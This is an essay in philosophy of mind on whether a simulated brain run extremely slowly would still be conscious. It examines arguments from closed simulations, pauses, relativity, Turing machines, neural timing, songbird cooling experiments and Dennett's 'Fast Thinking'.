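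Salom then states his Lemma 2, that the computer running such a simulation "can be arbitrarily slow". He argues in an appendix that if someone pauses the simulation and resumes it ten seconds later, the androids notice no gap. They also can't notice if the computer slows down a little, because they measure time only by events in the simulation. The same holds if a simulated second takes a thousand years. He needs the lemma because his next machine computes with marks in sand.

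The lemma drops the requirement that the android's computer work in real time, which all the earlier steps relied on. Salom notes in the appendix that this requirement is strictly necessary, since otherwise the android wouldn't behave like a person. An android that reacted a thousand times too slowly would miss every ball thrown to it. So every machine in the chain runs at the brain's pace until the bodies are removed. The behavioural theorem covers the slow simulation only if "the same behaviour" means the same as timed by simulated clocks, and Salom doesn't argue for that reading. The theorem doesn't count against the slow simulation, because it allows agents that behave differently to have the same experience. But the case for the lemma has to come from what the androids could notice.

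### The argument in five premises

Without the androids, the argument looks like this:

1. The simulation is closed.
2. Its inhabitants can judge time only by comparing simulated events with one another.
3. A change of pace therefore leaves every state, memory and report in the simulation as it was.
4. Two runs that are alike in these respects are either both conscious or both not.
5. The fast run is conscious.

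It follows that the slow run is conscious too.

A short program shows why premise 3 is true. Its world contains a clock and an "inhabitant", which is only a remembered clock reading and a report of how far the clock has moved since.

```
clock = 1
memory = 0
repeat 4 times:
    report = clock - memory
    print clock, memory, report
    memory = clock
    clock = clock + 1
```

| Round | Clock | Memory | Report | Elapsed time at a nanosecond a round | Elapsed time at a century a round |
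|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 nanosecond | 100 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 nanoseconds | 200 years |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 nanoseconds | 300 years |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 nanoseconds | 400 years |

The report is always 1. It would still be 1 if the second round took a nanosecond and the third a century.

The same reasoning works for a program of any size. A closed simulation has no inputs, so its state x(t) follows the rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)), and applying f to the starting state t times gives x(t). The machine takes a total time of d₁ + d₂ + … + d_t, where each d is the duration of one step, but none of these durations appears in the calculation of x(t). What an inhabitant remembers or says at step t depends only on x(t), so it can't depend on the durations.

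Slowing a computer can change a program's trace in some cases, but engineers can deal with them. A program that reads the computer's own clock would produce a different trace on a slower machine, but such a program isn't closed. If several processors share a memory and the result depends on which finishes first, a change of pace could alter the result, so the processors have to wait for one another. Chance events in the brain are no obstacle, because Salom allows the computer to use a list of random numbers prepared beforehand, and both runs can use the same list.

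Premise 3 is therefore a fact about deterministic programs, and someone who doubts that slow minds are conscious has no reason to deny it. But it covers only the states that the program specifies. The two machines differ physically in many other ways, such as how long a voltage lasts or how much heat the chips give off each second. Premise 4 is the claim that none of these differences affects whether anyone is conscious, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

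### What it means that nobody notices

The remark that nobody inside would notice, which seems to support premise 4, is ambiguous because "notice" has two meanings. In the first sense, a system notices a change if the change affects its memories or reports. A thermostat can notice a cold draught in this sense. In the second, noticing is itself an experience, so someone must have it. The program shows only that slowing goes unnoticed in the first sense. If the slow run contains no experience at all, the slowing also goes unnoticed in the second sense, because there is nobody to have the experience of noticing it.

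Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the slow run is conscious. She reads the whole trace and finds no complaint about missing time. She would have found none whether or not the run was conscious, so the trace gives her no reason to change her estimate. Tononi and Koch would deny that even a fast run on an ordinary computer was conscious, yet the simulated people in it would also report no change of speed.

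There is a problem with the broader principle that a difference nobody inside can detect makes no difference to experience. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post, discusses a technique called Time Warp, in which several processors each simulate part of a world and some run ahead of the others. If one of them receives a late message that should have affected an earlier moment, it returns to that moment and recalculates everything after it. A simulated person might break her arm in the discarded calculation and again in the new one, but she would remember only one break. If she felt pain in the discarded calculation too, this run would contain twice as much pain as a run without the repetition, yet leave her with exactly the same memories.

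The post also discusses Hashlife, a program for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. Hashlife stores the results of patterns it has already computed, so it can move parts of the grid many steps forward without calculating the steps between. A conscious being encoded in the grid couldn't feel these jumps. But then nobody inside would notice if a program that could predict the final state went straight to it, or if the simulation never started.

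Some writers accept this. The blog post ends by favouring the idea that every world mathematics can describe exists, whether or not anyone simulates it, and Moravec likewise treats a simulation as a window on a world that exists without it. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on observers and physics, holds that running a closed simulation only displays the simulated world. One reader of the blog post objected that if he punches someone and wants to know whether it hurt, it doesn't help to learn that all possible punches exist somewhere. His objection applies here too, because the question was whether this slow machine produces an experience. If running the machine makes no difference, its speed doesn't matter, but only because nothing else about the machine matters either.

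A defender of slow minds can avoid this result by making premise 4 stricter. Kanai and Ma say that neither a written description of a brain nor a film of one is conscious, because neither has the brain's causal organization, which includes how it would respond to interference. So the premise should also require that the two runs would have done the same things in other circumstances. The slow run meets this condition. If the engineers had put sugar in the coffee, the slow program would have calculated a sweet taste, as the fast one would. A film fails the condition because it would still show the woman calling the coffee bitter, and a program that never starts fails it because it does nothing in any circumstances.

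With this revision, accepting premise 4 means ignoring little except duration. Many functionalists will do so willingly, but not every version of functionalism requires it. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, an essay critical of the view, distinguishes a "theoretical" version, which doesn't specify a speed, from a "practical" one about simulations that run as fast as the real world. Someone who holds only the practical version accepts premise 5 but isn't committed to premise 4.

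### At what speed would experience stop?

Defenders of slow minds often ask their opponents at what speed an experience, such as the taste of coffee, would disappear. Going from a millisecond a step to a century a step takes about 42 halvings of speed. If the taste disappears all at once, crossing one particular speed must be enough to end it, which would be remarkable. If it fades, the woman becomes as wrong about her own experience as Joe in Chalmers's fading qualia argument. The challenge is especially effective against anyone who thinks of a simulated brain as a program that generates a series of very long numbers, because it is hard to see how a longer wait for the next number could take away a taste. *Mathematical Consciousness*, a blog post inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, describes a simulated brain this way.

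The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad faced a form of this challenge in an email discussion of Chalmers's work. Joe Hudson argued that computation is by definition independent of how a machine carries it out, so if speed matters, cognition can't be computation alone. In *Re: Chalmers*, Harnad (2001) accepted this, said it had no strong implications, and described cognition as "computation executed sufficiently quickly". Hudson was right that this gives up the idea that the order of the steps is enough for cognition. Harnad's reply shows that giving it up isn't absurd, but he didn't say how fast the computation must be.

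Being unable to name the speed at which a slowing mind would stop being conscious doesn't prove that there isn't one. In the sorites paradox, which an update to the blog post about Hashlife mentions, nobody can say which grain must be removed before a heap of sand stops being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Consciousness might likewise have a vague boundary as a mind slows. This reply is less attractive to those who, like Chalmers, doubt that consciousness has borderline cases. They would have to accept a sharp boundary that nobody knows how to find.

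Some sharp boundaries in physics involve speed. An aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls, and a spinning top that turns too slowly falls over. Both fall because gravity pulls as hard as ever while their motion slows. In a closed simulation, the effects of gravity slow down along with the plane, so the plane stays up. These examples therefore don't show that there is a speed below which the woman stops tasting her coffee.

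The critic therefore needs a process outside the program that keeps its ordinary pace and that matters to experience. Some physical processes may meet the first condition. A changing magnetic field, for example, induces a voltage proportional to how fast it changes, so if the same change takes a trillion times as long, the voltage is a trillion times smaller. Nobody has shown that experience depends on effects like this, but if it did, slowing the machine could remove it. There would then be a threshold speed for experience, just as there is a speed below which a dynamo turns too slowly to light a lamp.

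In *The pen and paper argument against computational functionalism*, Vasco reposted an entry from a debate website that mentions a more general proposal. A functionalist could use the thermodynamics of computing to add a "spatiotemporal intensity constraint", which would presumably require enough activity within a small enough region and time. If each step of the coffee simulation uses the same energy in both runs, the slow run's average power is about three trillion times lower, because it spreads that energy over a century. According to the entry, such a constraint could be hard to justify and would depart from some of the usual reasons for being a functionalist, although it might lead to testable predictions. Questioning the simulated woman wouldn't test them, because by premise 3 she gives the same answers on both sides of any threshold.

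### What happens during a pause

Salom's pause button does on a larger scale what a computer does whenever it pauses programs in turn to share its processor among them. ImperialViolet's *Why you should believe John* (2007) applies this to minds, arguing that a machine that switches between two simulated people runs each at half speed without changing the computation. In a digital computer, slowing down often means pausing for longer. If engineers lower a chip's clock rate, its transistors still switch quickly at each tick, then stay idle longer before the next one.

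During the pause, the simulated woman probably has no experience. Salom claims that experience happens at the same time as the physical activity that produces it, and that activity stops when the program is paused. Her state is still stored, like the text in a closed book. But if a stored state were enough for experience, a woman paused in mid-sip would taste coffee for as long as her state was stored.

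When the program resumes, the simulated person doesn't feel that she has been away. A person who wakes from a deep sleep may be hungry or stiff, or see that it has become light, but nothing in the simulation changes during the pause. So an outside clock can show a gap in her experience without her experiencing one.

An argument about time raises a further question, whether there is any gap for her at all. In *Time Without Change*, Shoemaker (1969) imagined a universe with three regions, each of which freezes at regular intervals. As Futility Closet's *Giving Pause* (2016) summarizes it, each freeze lasts a year, and the regions freeze every third, fourth and fifth year. People in a frozen region observe no time passing and become aware again when the freeze ends. Since 3, 4 and 5 all divide 60, the whole universe should freeze every sixtieth year, and Shoemaker took this as a reason to think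 that time can pass when nothing changes. In *Could Time be Change?*, Corish (2009) objects that Shoemaker assumed what he wanted to prove by taking for granted an absolute time that flows equally in frozen and unfrozen regions. Perhaps no time passes where nothing changes, even if it passes elsewhere.

Even if Corish is right, it doesn't follow that no time passes for the paused woman and that her experience is continuous, because a paused computer isn't a frozen region. The program's state stands still, but the computer's atoms vibrate, its disk slowly decays and a clock on the wall keeps ticking. To say that no time passes for her, one has to treat the simulated world as a region with its own time, which goes beyond Corish's point. She also has less evidence than Shoemaker's people, who could work out the pattern of freezes from what happened in other regions, because a closed simulation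 has no other regions to observe.

A pause after every step might matter even if a single pause doesn't. Salom argues that what someone experiences during a period doesn't depend on what happens before or after it, except through memory, so a pause between two periods changes neither experience. But suppose the shortest possible experience takes 100 milliseconds of brain activity, or 100 steps of the coffee simulation. A single pause then interrupts at most one of the woman's many experiences. In the slow run, a century-long wait follows every step, so every experience is interrupted. This makes no difference if an experience can survive interruptions. Someone who thinks it can't could agree with Salom that a ten-second pause is harmless, but reject his conclusion about a second stretched over a thousand years.

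### The fast traveller

Pauses are a feature of computers, and some people would prefer an argument that doesn't mention computation. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* disputes a related claim about how much simulated lives at different speeds are worth to those who live them. In a comment on the paper, a reader proposed imagining two brains with the same material and wiring that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. But the laws of physics set the rates at which atoms and molecules behave, so two identical brains side by side can't differ in the speed of everything that happens in them. The nearest natural equivalent to slowing a whole brain is sending it away at very high speed.

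According to special relativity, a clock that moves past the Earth at speed v runs slow by Earth clocks by a factor of

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 87% of the speed of light, γ is about 2, so a traveller's brain takes two seconds of Earth time to do what would otherwise take one. To match the slow run of the coffee simulation, she would have to travel within about 5 parts in 10²⁶ of the speed of light. Nobody thinks that she would lose consciousness on the way.

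Toby, a commenter on Vasco's post, used this to answer people who find it strange that a moment of experience could take a thousand years. Vasco replied that the traveller's brain runs normally in its own frame of reference, whereas functionalists say a computation could be conscious however slowly it ran in its own frame. The closest real case he could think of was a brain preserved by freezing, and he doesn't believe such brains are conscious. Toby responded that the Earth's frame is as valid as the traveller's, and that every process in her brain really is slow in the Earth's frame.

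They are both right about the physics, but the example supports less than Toby wants. It does refute the view that a conscious process has to be fast by every clock, because nobody would be conscious if that were true. The slowing is mutual, so the people on Earth are slow by the traveller's clocks, and all human brains barely run in the reference frame of a cosmic ray.

A slow computer is slow by a clock sitting next to it, and observers moving at different speeds all agree on what that clock shows between one step and the next, even though they disagree about many durations. They also agree that the traveller's neurons still respond to one another within milliseconds by a clock she carries, and that the atoms in them vibrate as many times per signal as they always did. The computer's atoms, however, keep vibrating at their usual rate during a century-long wait. (Vasco's frozen brain isn't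 a good test either, since its processes have almost stopped, and not in proportion.) Someone might believe that the parts of a conscious system must affect one another within a few tens of milliseconds, by a clock that travels with them. That person can expect the traveller to taste her coffee and still deny that the woman in the slow simulation tastes hers.

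## Whether the order of steps is enough or their duration matters

The theory of computation covers the number of steps but not how long they last, so a limit of a few tens of milliseconds has no place in it. Computational functionalists can use this fact to argue directly that consciousness doesn't depend on speed. Their argument doesn't rely on what anyone inside a simulation could notice, so it applies to simulations that take input from outside as well as closed ones.

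### What a Turing machine leaves out

A run of a Turing machine is a series of configurations, each consisting of the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Even the "running time" of such a machine is only a number of steps, n + 1 for the small machine that adds 1 to a row of n strokes. The argument for speed independence is short:

1. Whether a system is conscious depends only on which computation it carries out.
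2. A computation is a series of configurations in a certain order.
3. The fast run and the slow run of a program go through the same series in the same order.

It follows that the two runs are either both conscious or both not.

Mogensen discusses a version of this argument about the welfare of simulated people in *Welfare and felt duration*, and his objection applies here too. Critics of computational theories of mind have complained for decades that Turing machines leave out time. Mogensen thinks people who make the argument treat this limitation of the model as a fact about minds. Similarly, a metro map leaves out the distances between stations, but that is no evidence about whether distance matters. That depends on whether a traveller is deciding where to change trains or whether to walk.

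The argument is still valid, but functionalists who count timing as part of a computation, as in the airbag example, can reject its second premise.

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, whom Mogensen quotes, argued in 1995 that cognition unfolds in real time, so a full account of it must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time". They thought it hopeless to add timing to a model that lacked it. Andy Clark, Daniel Weiskopf and Gualtiero Piccinini have answered that modellers can add timing by assuming how long the brain takes for each operation. Suppose a program searches a remembered list of names one at a time, and a psychologist assumes that a brain needs 40 milliseconds for each name. The psychologist can then predict that people will take 160 milliseconds longer to search eight names than four, and can easily check this.

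Neither position settles whether a slow mind would be conscious. If Clark and the others are right, the 40 milliseconds are a fact about the brain doing the search, and a machine that took 40 years for each name would still be doing the same search. But they accept that the steps alone leave out something true of human minds. Mogensen concludes only that we should presume any timeless model of the basis of consciousness to be incomplete, and an incomplete model might still include everything that consciousness depends on.

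Laboratory work supports van Gelder and Port's view that timing is basic to what brains do. In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the UCLA neuroscientist calls timing a universal property of neural circuits. His group kept slices of brain tissue alive, stimulated them with pulses of light and found that the neurons learned to predict when a pulse would come. He contrasts brains with transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A transformer receives all the words of a passage at once, each with a label for its position, so it can tell "I am" from "am I" without keeping track of time. The experiment shows that neural tissue can learn an interval, though few people would call a slice of tissue conscious. It doesn't show that the interval has to have a particular length, since tissue that ran a thousand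 times slower might learn pulses a thousand times further apart.

### Ratios, durations and simultaneous events

People who say that timing matters may mean the ratios between durations or the durations themselves. Van Gelder's example of a steam engine's governor, which Seth retells in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, helps to show the difference. The governor has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and reduces the flow of steam. Van Gelder used it as an example of a device that does its job without computing anything. Its timing matters, because if the balls alone took ten times as long to respond, the valve would close too late. But if the engine, the steam and the balls all slowed down tenfold, and the balls fell more slowly to match, the valve would close at the same point in the engine's cycle as before.

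This holds for any system that obeys a law of the form

dx/dt = F(x),

where x is the state of the system and F gives the rate at which it changes. If every rate is k times smaller, the system passes through the same states in the same order, with the same ratios between durations:

x_slow(kt) = x(t).

So even if a mind is more like a governor than a Turing machine, it doesn't follow that a mind has to run at a particular speed.

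A circuit of three neurons shows what happens to timing in each kind of slow machine. Suppose neuron A fires, neuron B fires 10 milliseconds later, and both send signals to neuron C. Each signal raises C's voltage by one unit. The increase then fades, so that after t milliseconds a fraction e^(−t/20) of it remains. C fires if the total increase reaches 1.5 units. When B's signal arrives, e^(−10/20), or about 0.61, of the increase from A's signal remains. The total is 1.61, so C fires.

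In a network slowed uniformly to the pace of the slow coffee simulation, each millisecond takes a century. B fires 1,000 years after A, and the 20 in the formula becomes 2,000 years. The fraction left is e^(−1,000/2,000), which is again 0.61, and C fires. If C had kept its ordinary pace while the others slowed, A's signal would have faded within a second and C would never have fired.

A serial emulation with fixed steps reaches the same result by arithmetic. C's voltage is a number in memory, which the processor multiplies by 0.951 at every step. After ten steps the number is 0.61, the processor adds 1 for B's signal, and the program records that C fires. But the physical time between A's and B's firings depends on the order in which the processor updates the neurons. The firings are nearly 1,100 years apart if it updates A at the start of each century and B at the end, and a little over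 900 years apart if it does the reverse.

An event-driven emulation takes longer to compute busy moments than calm ones, so the gap between A's firing and B's also depends on how active all the other neurons are. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second on average, the processor has to process about a billion other firings between A's and B's.

| | Brain | Uniformly slowed network | Serial emulation, fixed steps | Serial emulation, event by event |
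|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between A and B | 10 milliseconds | 1,000 years | 900 to 1,100 years | Depends on other neurons |
| Part of A's signal left | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61, as a stored number | 0.61, as a stored number |
| Neurons that fire together in the brain | Together | Together | Up to a century apart | One after another |

If the program only has to represent the right durations, all three slow machines qualify. If the ratios between physical durations also have to be right, the uniformly slowed network qualifies but the event-driven emulation doesn't. The emulation with fixed steps comes close, because its error is never more than one step.

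A requirement that events be simultaneous is harder to define, because two neurons in a real brain hardly ever fire at exactly the same instant. Anyone who proposes it has to say how far apart the events can be. If the limit is a tenth of the cycle of some brain rhythm, the requirement is about a ratio, and a very slow emulation with fixed steps may satisfy it. If the limit is five milliseconds by an outside clock, the requirement is about absolute duration and rules out every slow mind. If the events instead have to overlap, a uniformly slowed network qualifies, but a serial emulation doesn't at any speed, because its processor updates one neuron at a time.

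Even an absolute duration is a ratio to something that hasn't slowed down, such as the vibrations of atoms in a clock. A neuroscientist who sets a limit of a few tens of milliseconds therefore still has to explain why that ratio affects experience.

Studies of how fast people become conscious of things can't supply her limit. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel have argued that conscious vision is slow, partly on the basis of postdiction, in which a later event changes how someone perceives an earlier one. Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see*, reply that conscious perception can emerge around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus. Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, denies that postdiction sets any lower bound on how fast conscious perception can be. They disagree about how quickly a brain running at its ordinary pace produces an experience, and none of them estimates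 how slowly a brain could produce one.

### Seth's argument from time

Seth uses the same fact about Turing machines to argue against computational functionalism. In his view, living tissue has to resist decay at every moment, so brain activity is tied to continuous physical time in a way that an algorithm's steps are not. He adds that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next. He presents this as one consideration among several.

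The point about decay is no objection to an evenly slowed living brain, because damage would slow down along with repair, as it would in a slowed cell.

The argument may also not work against programs. A computer runs in time even if its algorithm is outside time, and Seth notes that computers use a lot of energy to keep their 1s and 0s from changing. In the slow coffee simulation, the machine would have to protect every digit for a century before the next step. Seth can reply that this upkeep is separate from the calculation, whereas in a brain the two are often the same activity. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. That is a real difference between neurons and chips, but it does not depend on how fast the simulation runs.

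The point about flow doesn't concern slowness either. A digital computer moves between states in jumps even when it runs faster than a brain, and an evenly slowed brain would still change continuously. Running a program more slowly can even bring it closer to a continuous process, because it leaves time for smaller steps. Suppose a simple program reduces C's voltage by a twentieth of its current value every simulated millisecond. After 10 simulated milliseconds, 0.599 of the original voltage remains, compared with 0.607 in the continuous process. With steps a tenth as long, 0.606 remains. Seth could reply that the program still changes in jumps, however small. But Mogensen cites experiments that seem to show that ordinary human experience is a succession of discrete frames. If it is, we may experience a smooth flow even though our experience doesn't flow smoothly.

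The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports a useful test, from Leonard Dung's reply to Seth, for arguments like this one. An argument that only living things are conscious must identify a feature that only living things can have and give a reason to think that consciousness requires it. Activity in continuous physical time isn't unique to living things, since a steam governor has it. A brain under general anaesthesia has it too, so it doesn't distinguish conscious brains from unconscious ones. It could still be necessary for consciousness, as oxygen is for a human brain, but Seth would need a further argument to show that.

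### Synchrony and electrical fields

Some proposals about consciousness are more specific about timing. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth mentions that in 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked conscious perception to neurons firing in synchrony at roughly 40 cycles a second. He also lists fine-grained timing and electromagnetic fields among the things brains might depend on that Turing computation leaves out. He doesn't work out what such proposals would mean for a slowed mind.

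At 40 cycles a second, one cycle takes 25 milliseconds. In a brain slowed to the pace of the coffee simulation, it would take 2,500 years, but neurons that had reached the peak of the cycle together would still do so. The slowed brain would therefore be able to meet the requirements for consciousness if neurons only had to be in step with one another, but not if they had to complete 40 cycles a second by an outside clock. The second requirement is harder to justify, because the rhythm's speed depends on how quickly neurons charge, fire and recover. Those processes have slowed by the same factor, so the rhythm still has the same relation to everything the neurons do.

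In a serial emulation, the numbers that represent neurons rise and fall together, but the processor works on only one of them at a time. Someone who thinks that physical synchrony produces consciousness would probably say that this machine only represents synchrony, even if it ran in real time.

Views on which consciousness belongs to the brain's electrical field need a closer look at the physics. When current I flows out of a small patch of a neuron into the fluid around it, it produces a voltage at distance r of roughly

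V = I / (4πσr),

where σ is the conductivity of the fluid. If the same charge takes k times as long to flow out, the current is k times smaller. In a perfectly uniform slowing, the charged particles in the fluid also drift k times more slowly, which makes σ smaller by the same factor, so the voltage doesn't change. But if someone put slow neurons into ordinary salt water, the voltage between them would be k times weaker, or about three trillion times weaker at one millisecond a century. The magnetic part of the field would weaken in both cases, because it depends on the current alone.

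So a field theorist might consider one slowed brain conscious and another not, depending on what had slowed down and which part of the field mattered. On such a theory, the woman wouldn't taste her coffee even in the fast run on an ordinary computer, because the field around the chips comes from their own circuits and looks nothing like the field of the brain they simulate.

### The mirroring principle

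Experiences of time give another reason to think that duration matters. According to the mirroring principle, which Mogensen takes from a 2014 paper by Phillips, an experience that represents a temporal property must have that property. An experience of change must itself change, and an experience of a note as lasting a second must itself last a second. Mogensen calls the position controversial and doesn't rely on it.

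If the principle covers absolute durations, the woman in the slow run would be badly wrong about her own experience, much like Joe in the fading qualia argument. She says that the bitter taste lasted about a second, but the activity behind it took 100,000 years, and an experience that long couldn't represent a second. The principle restricts what her experience could be like if she had one, but it doesn't imply that she has none. To reach that conclusion, someone would have to add that she can't be so badly mistaken, and that it is easier to believe she feels nothing.

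The principle is more plausible for order and ratios. When people listen to music, they can hear that one note is twice as long as another without hearing how many seconds either lasts. If experience represents durations only in relation to one another, a uniformly slowed brain satisfies the principle, because slowing every process equally preserves the ratios between their durations. A serial emulation may not satisfy it, because two notes that the woman hears together as a chord would depend on updates that happen one after the other. This problem would not arise if the smallest part of an experience corresponds to a whole round of updates rather than a single update.

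Retentionalists reject mirroring. As Chuard explains in *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents*, they hold that an experience can represent events at different times without itself being extended in time, just as a reader can take in the words "a hundred years" in less than a second. On this view, how long the process takes doesn't determine how much time the woman experiences, so the slow run poses no special problem.

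Chuard discusses an experiment by Moutoussis and Zeki that seems to favour some link between the timing of brain activity and what people experience. When a moving object changes colour and direction at the same moment, people tend to see the colour change first, apparently because the brain processes motion more slowly. But the experiment doesn't show that the delay must have a fixed length. If a whole brain slowed down, the delay would grow with everything else, and colour would still seem to change slightly before direction.

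A further objection to mirroring is that the most basic experiences may not take any time at all. Builes and Impagnatiello argue in *Experience and Time* that if they did, what someone experiences now would depend implausibly on the future. Suppose, for example, that the shortest possible experience needs 100 milliseconds of brain activity, and the slow simulation is halfway through one. Whether the woman is experiencing anything now would then depend on whether the machine is still running in 5,000 years. People who believe that experiences are extended in time already accept this kind of dependence over a few milliseconds, so they may accept it over millennia. But if Builes and Impagnatiello are right, an experience can't have the duration it represents, and the mirroring principle is false for durations at any speed.

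### Cooling part of a brain

Researchers can slow a small part of a brain by cooling it, though no one can slow a whole brain evenly. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) cooled parts of the brain in zebra finches to find out which part times their song. A zebra finch repeats a motif that lasts half a second to a second and is made up of syllables about 100 milliseconds long. The timing varies by only about 1% between performances. The researchers fitted birds with a 0.7-gram device that could cool an area called HVC on both sides of the brain while the birds sang.

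Cooling HVC lengthened the motif in all ten birds, by between 16.9% and 44.9%. On average, each degree of cooling lengthened the motif by 2.83%, the fine structure within syllables by 2.88% and the silent gaps between syllables by 3.70%. The sounds themselves changed very little. MIT News compared the effect to turning the drum of a music box more slowly.

Long and Fee also cooled RA, an area that receives signals from HVC and passes them towards the muscles. Cooling it by as much as 10 degrees in four birds had no detectable effect on the timing of the song, once they allowed for the device's slight cooling of HVC. They suggest that the neurons in HVC, each of which fires a single burst of about 6 milliseconds in every motif, set one another off in a chain. Cooling could then delay each link a little, and the delays would add up.

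This slows the song almost uniformly. At the average rates, 6 degrees of cooling would stretch a syllable of 100 milliseconds to about 117 and a gap of 50 milliseconds to about 61, so the ratio between them would fall from 2 to 1.92. The result shows that a network of living neurons can go through a precise sequence more slowly without disrupting it. But slowing part of a brain can also change the order of events. Bengalese finches vary the order of their syllables from one song to the next, and cooling HVC in these birds slows the song but also changes the chances of one syllable following another.

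None of this shows whether a slowed mind would be conscious. The researchers slowed one small area while the rest of the bird kept its normal pace, and they measured only its song. A 45% slowdown is also small enough to fit the view that consciousness requires signals to meet within a few tens of milliseconds.

Stronger cooling wouldn't make a better test, because it doesn't slow everything equally. When Long and Fee cooled RA by 10 degrees in anaesthetised birds, its neurons almost stopped firing spontaneously but still produced rapid bursts, which signals from HVC are known to drive. A person whose brain became cold enough would lose consciousness, but probably because some processes would fail before others. We couldn't learn from this whether a brain would stay conscious if all its processes slowed down together.

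Slowing a real brain would not settle the question, even with perfect equipment. If doctors slowed a woman's whole brain and her surroundings while she drank a cup of coffee, and then returned everything to normal speed, her report that the coffee tasted bitter would be no better evidence than the simulated woman's.

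## Minds that must keep pace with their surroundings

In a closed simulation, a woman and the coffee she drinks slow down together. A machine that has to act in our world must keep up with events that don't slow down with it. If it needs a week to decide to duck a ball, the ball will hit it first. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argues from cases like this that a system may need to be fast to count as a mind, but he doesn't argue that a slow system would feel nothing.

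### Dennett's proposition and Searle's

Dennett's reply to Searle begins with two propositions that sound alike. Searle's, which Dennett labels S, is that no computer program by itself could ever produce mental phenomena that are about something, as a human brain can. Dennett's own, D, is that no one could program an electronic digital computer to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being. Dennett thinks S is incoherent. He isn't convinced that D is true, but he considers it an ordinary empirical claim that it would be foolish to bet against.

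A robot with a digital computer in its head that caught balls, crossed busy roads and told good jokes would refute D but not S, because Searle says that such a robot "might be a total zombie".

Dennett approaches D through *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that they couldn't have brains, because no one can wire even five things to one another on a flat surface without two wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals can take turns at a crossing, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as ours, but it would lose a great deal of time waiting. An ordinary computer pays a similar price because it does one thing at a time. His case for D then runs roughly like this:

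1. To control swift action, a system has to finish its calculations before its surroundings have changed too much.
2. Brains manage this by doing millions or billions of things at once.
3. The response of each neuron may depend on further processing by the molecules inside it, which a computer would also have to copy.
4. A computer's parts are bigger than molecules, so the copy might fall behind.

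Dennett himself calls the third step unlikely, though not disproved, and describes this part of the argument as "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron can't take advantage of the speed of its molecules, because their effects have to spread and build up slowly before they change what the neuron does.

Computers have become much faster since then. Dennett cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the 1980s. Fugaku performs about 400 times Sejnowski's figure, yet its simulation of a mouse cortex still ran slower than a real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Paul Thagard thinks self-driving cars have refuted Searle. The cars seem to be better evidence against D than against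 Searle, since they show a computer controlling swift action, although of only one kind.

### The same program in beer cans

Dennett next imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times more slowly than the other. The slow one is made of beer cans and string, an example he borrows from Searle. He grants that in one sense the machines have the same capabilities, because they compute the same function. But only the fast one can steer a body through the world, so he says we may call it "literally a mind" and withhold "that honorific from its slow twin".

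The word "honorific" suggests a title that we award for what a system can do. Dennett denies that speed above some critical level has "some mysterious emergent effect". He says that slowing down the outside world would serve just as well, "if that made sense". In a universe where the events that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent being could also be a hundred times slower and lose nothing. If someone moved it to our universe, it would be helpless. He wonders whether some patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or only terribly slowed down, and remarks that the condition is crippling either way. (The term he uses for it, orthostatic hypotension, actually means a fall in blood pressure on standing up.)

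On this account, the beer cans could become a mind without changing at all, if everything around them slowed down enough. That is reasonable for practical intelligence. A chess player who needs an hour for each move may play very well by post but badly in a five-minute game. It would be strange to say the same about consciousness. Suppose everything around a woman with a headache sped up a million times, while her brain and body somehow carried on as before. She could no longer cope with anything, but it is hard to see why her head would stop hurting.

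Dennett doesn't say that a very slow simulated mind would be conscious. He thinks consciousness is Searle's real topic and leaves a full discussion for another occasion. But his chapter contains an argument he could use against a minimum speed for experience. He complains that the causal powers Searle attributes to brains have no detectable effect on behaviour, or even on what happens inside the body, so for all Searle can show, left-handed people might lack them. The same complaint would apply to a minimum speed unless it depended on a measurable physical process.

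According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin argues, against Dennett, that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would learn nothing about our own ability to understand languages. We couldn't fend for ourselves in a world arranged to suit those aliens, so by Dennett's test they could deny that we have minds.

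### Four places to put a slow mind

Suppose a machine simulates the woman's brain a million times slower than the original, so that one simulated second takes 11.6 days. What she loses depends on the surroundings the engineers give her.

They might begin by connecting the machine to a robot body in an ordinary kitchen.

| Event in the kitchen or outside | Time by our clocks | Simulated time that passes meanwhile |
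|---|---|---|
| A cup falls off the table | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| The coffee goes cold | 20 minutes | 1.2 milliseconds |
| A day and a night | 24 hours | 86 milliseconds |
| A year | 12 months | 32 seconds |
| An oak grows from an acorn | 100 years | 53 minutes |

If a simulated woman runs so slowly that a cup of coffee goes cold in about the time one of her neurons takes to fire, she can't respond to events in a kitchen in time to affect them. She has no practical intelligence there, and by Dennett's test we may refuse to call her a mind. She might do better at managing an oak wood, where the events that matter take decades.

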